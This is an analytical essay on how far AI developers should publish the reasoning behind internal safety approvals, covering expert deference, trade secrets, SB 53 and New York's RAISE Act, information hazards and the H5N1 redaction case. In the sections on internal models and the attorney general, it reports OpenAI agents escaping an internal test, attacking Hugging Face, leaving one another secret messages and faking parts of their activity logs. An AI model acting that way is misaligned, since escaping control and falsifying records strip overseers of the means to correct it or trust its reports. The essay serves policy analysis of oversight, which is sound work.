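Even when the reasoning is published, laypeople may hear one expert call the argument sound and another call it worthless. They probably shouldn't try to settle the technical question themselves, because, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out, training gives experts a significant edge. But Goldman argues that a novice can learn something by watching the dispute. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers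 are correct. He warns that quick, polished speakers can seem better informed than they are, so a written exchange is probably a safer guide than a televised debate.

In the example of the forty novices, a critic could write that 20 people in each group is too few. The developer might then repeat the trial with 400 people, explain why it thinks 20 is enough, or ignore the critic. Even a reader who has never heard of a confidence interval can tell these responses apart.

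Publishing an argument doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. If only three qualified people read it, the chance that one of them catches the mistake falls from 96 to 27 percent, and it is lower still if they share blind spots. A few external reviewers who study the confidential version for a month could catch more mistakes than a large public that skims the redacted one. The need for competent readers is therefore a strong reason to show the reasoning to someone outside the company, but a weaker reason to show it to everyone.

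### From a better guess to an authority

Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that outsiders should simply accept the verdict. Tony Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes weak from strong deference. People who defer weakly treat an expert's opinion as evidence and weight it by how reliable they have reason to think the expert is, as an outsider does when using Bayes' rule to update on an approval. People who defer strongly let the expert's belief replace their own reasoning.

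The usual defense of strong deference starts from a theory of practical authority. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, the arbitrator should base the ruling on the reasons that apply to them, and the ruling then replaces those reasons. If they kept weighing the reasons and obeyed only when they agreed with the ruling, they would gain nothing from having an arbitrator. Raz later made explicit the further condition that getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

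An AI developer's internal review could meet this standard for some customers. A business deciding whether to let a model handle its payroll wants to avoid costly errors, and so does the developer. The business may well choose better by following the reviewers' advice than by running a few tests of its own.

The standard fits badly for people who will never use the model. The reviewers aren't advising these people to do anything, and these people can't avoid the risk by ignoring the approval. Their reasons also differ from the company's, because they care about their own safety and what they might gain from the technology, while the company also has to consider its revenue and its rivals' next releases. If the reviewers are arbitrating between the company and the public, they are doing so while working for the company.

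Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, another person is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out myself. Ward objects that being more reliable than I am is a weak requirement. If I would be right 55 percent of the time and the reviewers 70 percent, I should trust their answer over mine, but they would still be wrong 30 percent of the time. Since belief comes in degrees, I can give their verdict a 70 percent chance of being right and decide that this isn't enough for a hospital.

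Ward uses an English murder case, *R v Dallagher*, to show what strong deference can do. A witness who claimed to be an expert in identifying people by their ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge said that jurors who were sure this evidence was correct could convict on it alone. The jury convicted, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the charges after DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's. The witness probably knew more about ear prints than anyone on the jury, but the jurors needed evidence that such comparisons were reliable, and the field was too primitive to provide it. Tests of whether an AI model would deceive its developers are also new, and an expert's confidence in them could be just as misleading.

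Zagzebski allows people to defer to someone for personal reasons, such as admiration for how that person forms beliefs. Ward argues that such reasons can't support a decision that has to be justified publicly, because other people may not share them. An engineer who has worked for years with a company's head of safety may reasonably trust that person's word, but a government minister who relies on it to decide against new rules owes the public reasons that people can examine.

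A company also has to be willing to help the people who rely on it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls promising the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which requires the authority to be "able, and prepared, to help" other people reach their own epistemic goals. A developer that won't say what its reviewers tested may be able to help outsiders understand the risk, but it isn't prepared to. Its reviewers could become authorities for outsiders on narrow questions if it published their methods, let people check their record and answered questions, but outsiders would then be relying on much more than the approval alone.

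### Reasons owed to people at risk

Suppose a tenant stores fireworks in the basement of an apartment building to sell at New Year. The tenant's brother, a qualified fire inspector, has looked at the basement and says it is safe. Suppose also that he is right, and the neighbors know he is nearly always right. They could believe him and still object that nobody asked them, since they bear the danger and the tenant keeps the profit. They could reasonably demand to know how many boxes there are and what the inspector assumed about the boiler. One neighbor may know that someone smokes down there. Another may accept the inspector's estimate of the risk but think the risk is too high for something that benefits only the tenant.

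According to the argument from legitimacy, anyone who exposes others to a risk those people did not choose owes them reasons they can contest. With the reasons, they can correct a false assumption, dispute how the risk was weighed against the benefit, or ask for changes. The argument applies even when the approval is correct. It covers everyone whose power supply or medical records a model could endanger, including people who have never used AI.

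One objection is that people impose risks on each other all the time without explaining themselves. A driver doesn't owe every pedestrian an argument for each trip. But drivers follow public traffic rules made by legislators, who can be voted out over them, and most pedestrians benefit from the roads too. If a legislature set a safety standard for AI models and a public body enforced it, a developer might likewise owe individuals less explanation, because the legislature would already have defended the standard in public.

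*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* analyzes government secrets in terms of the "content-independent character" of political authority, which means that a valid law binds people because of its source, whatever it requires. A company's safety committee has no such authority over people outside the company, so its internal approval lacks that backing.

A harder objection is that the argument seems to demand too much, since nearly everything a company does affects somebody. It seems right to scale the duty to the size of the risk and to how little choice people have about it. A customer who can switch to another model has a weaker claim than a patient whose hospital might be attacked. The duty also covers only what people need to contest the decision. The neighbors need to know how many boxes are in the basement, but not who supplied them. Courts have drawn a similar line for secret evidence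 by requiring, in some cases, that the person affected learn at least its gist.

### Secrets that people could accept

Sometimes a developer can't publish part of its reasoning without causing harm. Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The entry on publicity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test applies only to the maxim, which may leave room for secrecy about the action. For example, the police can openly defend using unmarked cars while keeping tonight's locations secret.

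Any developer can easily claim to pass a hypothetical test by maintaining that the public would approve if it knew the details. Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, requires an actual justification. He argues that a democracy can keep a policy or decision secret only if it decides openly that secrets of that kind are justified. Citizens can then debate whether there should be a secret without learning what it is.

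An AI developer could apply this idea by announcing a rule such as: "We withhold working attack methods until the flaws are fixed, and for no longer than 12 months. We never withhold sample sizes or the criteria for release. An external reviewer confirms that each redaction follows this rule." Outsiders would not need to know any of the attack methods to argue that 12 months is too long. By contrast, OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize where necessary, so people know that there will be secrets and roughly why, but the company decides what is "necessary". Google's silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed Thompson's test more plainly, because Google had not published the report even though its public policy at the time was to do so.

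Thompson was writing about governments, which citizens can vote out of office. When a company writes its own secrecy rule and posts it online, the people at risk still have no way to reject it. The rule would be closer to what Thompson had in mind if a legislature or regulator adopted it after hearing objections. Somebody would also have to check that the company followed it. Otherwise, even if people approved of a rule against publishing attack methods, the company could use it to hide a bad test result.

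### The case against transparency

Some philosophers argue that openness can make experts less trustworthy, or make the public worse at recognizing which experts deserve trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that we should aim to trust the trustworthy, and that more transparency doesn't reliably help us do that. It can give people more information than they can sort or assess, and people who expect everything they write to become public may write evasively. She thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

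A developer could confirm O'Neill's worry by publishing hundreds of test scores without saying which of them would have stopped the release. It could avoid much of the problem by publishing a few pages that give the claim, the main evidence, the assumptions and the decision rule, and promising to answer serious objections in writing. Publishing the minutes of the reviewers' meetings would be a mistake because, as O'Neill argues, someone with a doubt might not put it on record next time. The developer can publish the objections and its answers without naming who raised them.

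Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can appreciate. C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) argues that if experts have to justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that sound good, or stop acting on the ones they can't explain. An experienced tester might distrust a model because its answers seem too tidy, without being able to say what is wrong. If the public judges the company by the percentage of harmful requests its filter blocks, the reviewers have a strong incentive to improve that number and ignore the tester's suspicion.

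A single headline score would cause this harm. An argument written for other specialists would cause less of it, because they can understand more of the reasons, though even specialists may not share a hunch. Developers could protect hunches by letting reviewers hold a model back over a misgiving they can't explain, while still requiring them to explain their reasons for releasing one. The public would sometimes get a poor explanation for a delay, which is much less dangerous than a poor explanation for a release.

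Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). He argues that many people have a false picture of how good science works, so seeing how it really works can make them reject conclusions they ought to believe. In 2009, hackers released private emails in which climate scientists argued, complained about critics and discussed how to present their data. Many readers took the emails as proof of fraud, although several inquiries found none.

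Leaked or published chat messages from a safety team could mislead people in the same way, because good reviewers disagree and sometimes word things badly. A developer would do better to publish the main disagreements and explain how the reviewers resolved them. Some harm would remain, because anyone who believes that competent reviewers never disagree will be alarmed however careful the explanation is.

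John's argument is also much stronger for climate science than for AI developers. Openness did damage in 2009 because the scientists' conclusions deserved belief, and outsiders could know this from decades of published work by competing groups in many countries. Nobody can yet say the same of an internal safety review whose evidence only the company has seen. Outsiders who see only the approval can't tell whether the review was careful, in which case publishing the reasoning might reduce trust that the company deserved, or careless, in which case secrecy would preserve trust that it didn't deserve.

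## Trade secrets and what the law lets developers withhold

OpenAI reserves the right to redact its safety reports and gives protecting intellectual property as one reason. The Seoul pledge of 2024 made a similar exception for commercial secrets. The closest legal concept is the trade secret. Under California's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if it has economic value because other people don't generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Federal law and a 2016 EU directive use similar tests. Unlike a patent application, a trade secret isn't examined in advance, so a company can claim one for years before any court considers whether the claim is valid.

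A trade secret permanently loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on experiments and finds a way to train models that refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. If the developer publishes the method, rivals can copy it without paying for the experiments, and companies have less reason to fund such research. But when the secret is a safety method, the public also benefits from the copying.

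xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took an argument of this kind to court in December 2025. Its target was a separate California law under which developers must post high-level summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case has since gone to appeal. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that joined a brief defending the law, replies that basic disclosures can help people identify copyright problems, bias and market concentration. Much depends on whether a rival could copy anything from a high-level summary.

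American courts have treated recipes and safety data differently. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose health and safety data about pesticides, while generally protecting manufacturing processes. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company that submitted data after Congress adopted the rule was not owed compensation, because it knew the terms when it applied to sell the product. In 2002, by contrast, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. So a legislature can probably require AI developers to publish safety results as a condition of selling a model, but would have more trouble requiring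 them to publish training recipes.

O'Neill worries that openness will make people stop putting their doubts on record. That is a good reason to keep working documents private, but a much weaker one for withholding an argument that the developer writes for outside readers after the decision is made.

### What a developer could fairly keep back

*What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) sets out METR's views on what outsiders need. A developer's claim to secrecy has to be weighed against that need, and the claim is much stronger for some parts of a safety argument than for others.

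The trade secret claim is strongest for training methods, because a rival could use them directly. Publishing only a summary would usually protect them. For example, reviewers may rely on reading the model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, which works less well if the developer trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. The developer can say in one sentence whether it did so, without revealing anything else about how it trained the model.

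Capability results are different, because a rival can learn from a score how good a model is but very little about how to build one. Developers also publish scores freely when advertising. Future models might learn the answers to published test questions, and results for an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, but withholding the questions and delaying the results until release would solve both problems. Neither problem would justify leaving out the number of people in a trial.

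The design of a safety filter may be a real trade secret, and publishing it could also help attackers. Its coverage and test results are much less sensitive. A rival learns almost nothing from knowing that a filter covers network attacks, blocks 98 percent of harmful requests and held out for 60 hours against paid testers.

A company can lose a lot of money when people hear about an incident, but most of that loss comes from customers learning about a fault, not from competitors using the information. A developer might argue that the technical details are valuable because they would help a rival avoid the same mistake. That may be legally correct, but the public has good reason to want the details shared, because it benefits when other developers avoid the mistake. A summary could leave out customers' names and unfixed flaws.

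Reviewers' dissent has hardly any commercial value to a rival. The better reason to withhold it is to keep reviewers candid, but a developer can do that by publishing the dissent without their names.

Developers have the weakest case for withholding the final inference, the step from the evidence to "this risk is acceptable". No competitor can build a better model by learning why reviewers thought a 5-point difference was small enough. Summaries also convey this step worst, because a summary of an inference tends to give only its conclusion. If one premise is a genuine secret, the developer can mark the gap and publish the rest. A company that withholds its whole argument because it contains training methods is applying a strong case for secrecy to parts where the case is weak.

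### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Most of the law's duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

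| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
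| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain its cuts to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, on the same terms | No |
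| Who holds the original | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The EU's AI Office also receives it |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For misleading the Commission, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the European maximum would be $600 million. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and a good-faith statement is not a violation if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

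SB 53 requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments and their results. A developer that redacts a passage has to describe what kind of passage it cut and why, but one that leaves an awkward assumption out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it apparently has nothing to explain. In the invented trial with forty novices, the developer could report that "novices did slightly better with the model" without mentioning the size of the groups. The law would offer a remedy only if the summary were misleading enough to count as a false statement.

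SB 53 also doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary. The developer decides what to redact and keeps the original, which matters only if the attorney general investigates. The RAISE Act lacks this check too, but it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). That office could close the gap by requiring developers to disclose sample sizes and decision rules.

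The European approach shows officials more of a developer's reasoning but makes less of it public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that follows the Code, has the developer write a full model report before putting a model on the market and give independent evaluators access to the model's most capable versions. Someone outside the company can then read the complete argument, which neither state law guarantees. Everyone else has to defer to the AI Office without seeing enough of the argument to tell whether the office assessed it well.

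### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

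SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal models, the developer publishes only its general framework, which must describe how it manages the risks of internal use. It sends summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need the information may see them. New York has similar rules.

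Nobody has to announce that an internal model exists, so outsiders don't even see a statement that it was approved. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a report arguing that the model is safe to use. The information they would reserve for regulators is mainly the indicators of insider threats, which suggests that a company could summarize much of the rest in public.

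The duty to report incidents also has gaps, and it may not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Nothing in the public accounts suggests harm on that scale.

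A model deceiving its own developer can also count, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that behavior meets this standard. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, told the site that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The company has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

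### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In principle, this lets outsiders compare an internal decision with a public rule, and a dispute in February 2026 showed to what extent they can do so in practice.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it explained in the system card that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and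 had therefore broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had clarified in the system card that it required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in "proxy evaluations", and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

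The critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

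The published rule let the Midas Project make a specific accusation instead of only complaining that the release seemed reckless. The group could point to a condition that OpenAI agreed the model had triggered and a safeguard that OpenAI agreed it had not considered necessary. OpenAI had to respond, and its response revealed an extra condition and the kind of evidence behind its decision.

But outsiders who asked why the safeguards were missing were told that internal experts considered the model insufficiently autonomous to need them. That is close to approving a narrower claim without giving reasons. To contest it, outsiders would have needed a definition of long-range autonomy and the test result that would demonstrate it, both fixed before the release. Neither would help a rival much, so trade secrecy would be a poor excuse for withholding them.

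OpenAI had also written the rule it was interpreting, and it published its interpretation in the system card released with the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI arguably had to publish a justification if its interpretation narrowed the rule, but not if it only explained what the rule had always meant. The law's good-faith exception would not settle this, because it covers false statements and not a failure to follow the framework.

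The Midas Project had enough information to make a serious accusation but no way to get a ruling on it, because only the attorney general could have taken the question to court. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has blown past its own red lines* that Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston asked where the safeguards were now, since the models involved had clearly shown long-range autonomy. His question is fair for those models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about an earlier one. Several experts also thought the attack met the framework's definition of "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed on a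 plain reading but saw a possible loophole, because the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones the models used were severe enough.

### What the attorney general could obtain

California's Department of Justice announced a formal investigation over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16.

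The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the state proves this, the public had been relying on a false assurance about internal models, and no outsider could have checked it.

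The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. Still, if an attorney general with subpoena power has to sue over redacted documents, the duty to keep originals for five years protects the public less than it seems to.

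### Two proposals for federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed national rules in June 2026. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology analyzed OpenAI's June 2 proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The proposal would require developers to publish frameworks and reports on how they evaluate severe risks and make deployment decisions. They would also have to explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed, which is closer to safety reasoning than the summaries SB 53 requires. But they could make "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information".

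"Proprietary information" is a looser category than trade secrets, because a company could apply the label to almost any internal document without showing that secrecy gives it economic value. Khan considers the categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything" and objects that the developer would both write the report and decide what to cut from it. The annual audit in OpenAI's plan would not solve this, because auditors would check whether the company followed its framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan proposes specifying what a report must contain, filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. These changes would also fix the main weakness of SB 53.

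OpenAI's plan would eventually require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to independently test the most capable models before release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so outsiders could see where the two disagreed. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's reason is that no single institution should be the gatekeeper. Khan accepts that this is a legitimate value, but points out that the plan removes the only means of blocking a release and that the testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

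Eight days later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish summaries of test results, system cards and regular risk reports. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of the evaluations and risk reports. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. Outsiders would get a second opinion on the argument itself, though its value would depend on what the evaluator could see and was allowed to publish.

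Khan complains that OpenAI hires and pays its own auditors, and the same complaint could apply to Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding, which could make evaluators less dependent on any one client. Anthropic acknowledges that a power to block releases also risks government overreach, and it proposes safeguards against misuse.

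The companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if this happens before CAISI has working tests, nothing functional will replace the state rules. Anthropic would accept federal preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, despite support from both companies.

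## Dangerous information and ways to prove a claim without publishing it

California and New York also let developers redact their safety documents to protect the public. This is a better reason for withholding information than trade secrecy, because publishing something dangerous may harm the outsiders who asked to see it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People now often shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it for the information itself.

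Bostrom distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, and three matter most in reports on AI models. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or code that exploits a software flaw. An idea hazard needs no details, because learning that something is possible can be enough to make a capable person start working on it. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a report that singles out the most promising one shortens the search.

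Bostrom's term "information hazard" also covers risks that threaten only the company, such as a rival obtaining its intellectual property, and AI developers sometimes withhold results that would speed up their competitors. A developer that cites information hazards should therefore say whom the information would endanger. Bostrom doesn't try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so identifying a hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold the information. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

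### Separating the details from the argument

Most of a safety argument is not dangerous to publish. In the invented trial with forty novices, an attacker could use the attack tasks and the filter's design. Knowing that each group had 20 people, or that the developer had agreed to accept a difference of 10 percentage points, would not help anyone break into a network.

Anthropic's researchers had to separate the two in April 2026, when they wanted to describe the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview while more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) 181 times, while an earlier model,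 Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, the researchers ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview reached grade five, complete control of the target, on ten targets. Opus 4.6's highest grade was three, which it reached once.

Readers can see from these results how large the jump was without learning how to attack anything that is still vulnerable. But they can't calculate a success rate for the Firefox test because the researchers didn't give the exact number of attempts, even though publishing it wouldn't have helped attackers. The researchers did disclose, in a footnote, the important fact that their target lacked the browser's sandbox and other defenses. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the result as 181 "usable attacks", but an attacker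 would also have had to get past those defenses in an ordinary browser.

Publishing a safety argument can itself be dangerous. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 99 percent of attempts to misuse a model by one route and 40 percent by another. An outsider judging the risk most needs to know about the weaker route, but publishing that information would also show attackers which route to use. The same problem arises when the whole argument concerns a new way to cause harm that reviewers have thought of. Even the questions used to test a model on nuclear weapons can be secret, so government specialists run the test.

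A developer in this position could publish a vaguer statement: "Our monitoring is much weaker against one kind of misuse, and we accept this because other safeguards cover it." It could give the withheld details to an external reviewer, who would report whether they support the conclusion. If the details concern a software flaw, the developer could also promise to publish them later, since the flaw is much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. Waiting doesn't help in the same way with a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, because the method stays dangerous.

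### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous finding without its details concerned the H5N1 bird flu virus. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two research teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted the other to *Science*.

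The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both papers before publication. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The recommendation was not binding. In an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members wrote that their advice was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences.

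Meanwhile, the government tried to set up a way for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They had to settle who would qualify, which organization would decide, how to send the details securely to laboratories around the world, and whether those laboratories could keep them confidential. They saw no practical way to do this quickly. Some pointed out that the teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results, though it thought such a system might be necessary in the future.

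The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. It also had unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations could help laboratories recognize dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority concluded from Fouchier's paper that his viruses did appear to have both properties. Kawaoka thought a better understanding of the public health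 benefits had influenced the board, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The government approved publication in April, as HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Redaction failed here partly because the dangerous details were also the useful ones, which is rarely true of AI safety arguments. Laboratories watching for a pandemic wanted to know the mutations themselves, whereas an outsider judging the release of an AI model mostly needs sample sizes, thresholds and assumptions. But readers can fill in the gaps in a redacted AI safety argument too. If a system card reports that a well-known technique defeated a filter, blacking out the technique's name will protect very little.

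AI developers could learn more from how the board explained its own decision. It published its grounds, the vote and the minority's reasons, but left out the dangerous material. Outsiders could see that a third of the voting members wanted to withhold Fouchier's results, and which factual question divided the board. They still had to take the classified briefing on trust, but they learned far more than they would have from a statement that biosecurity experts had approved publication.

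The case shows that experts with full access can disagree about whether a detail is dangerous. A developer makes the same kind of judgement when it redacts something "for safety", usually without disclosing whether its reviewers disagreed. The case doesn't show that the board's first recommendation was wrong, because both the papers and the other evidence had changed by the time of the second.

### What developers report about dangerous abilities

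McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test concerns, and which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent
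- the number of questions, their format and how the developer graded the answers
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability
- the scores and their uncertainty
- how human experts did, or another useful comparison
- the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them

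A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Hardly any of the information these criteria call for would help someone make a weapon. Where a detail might, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body. They also ask for a sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out. Their own example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows that the model had to write a detailed protocol and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test.

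The standard covers only how well a developer describes its tests. A report can satisfy every criterion even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice.

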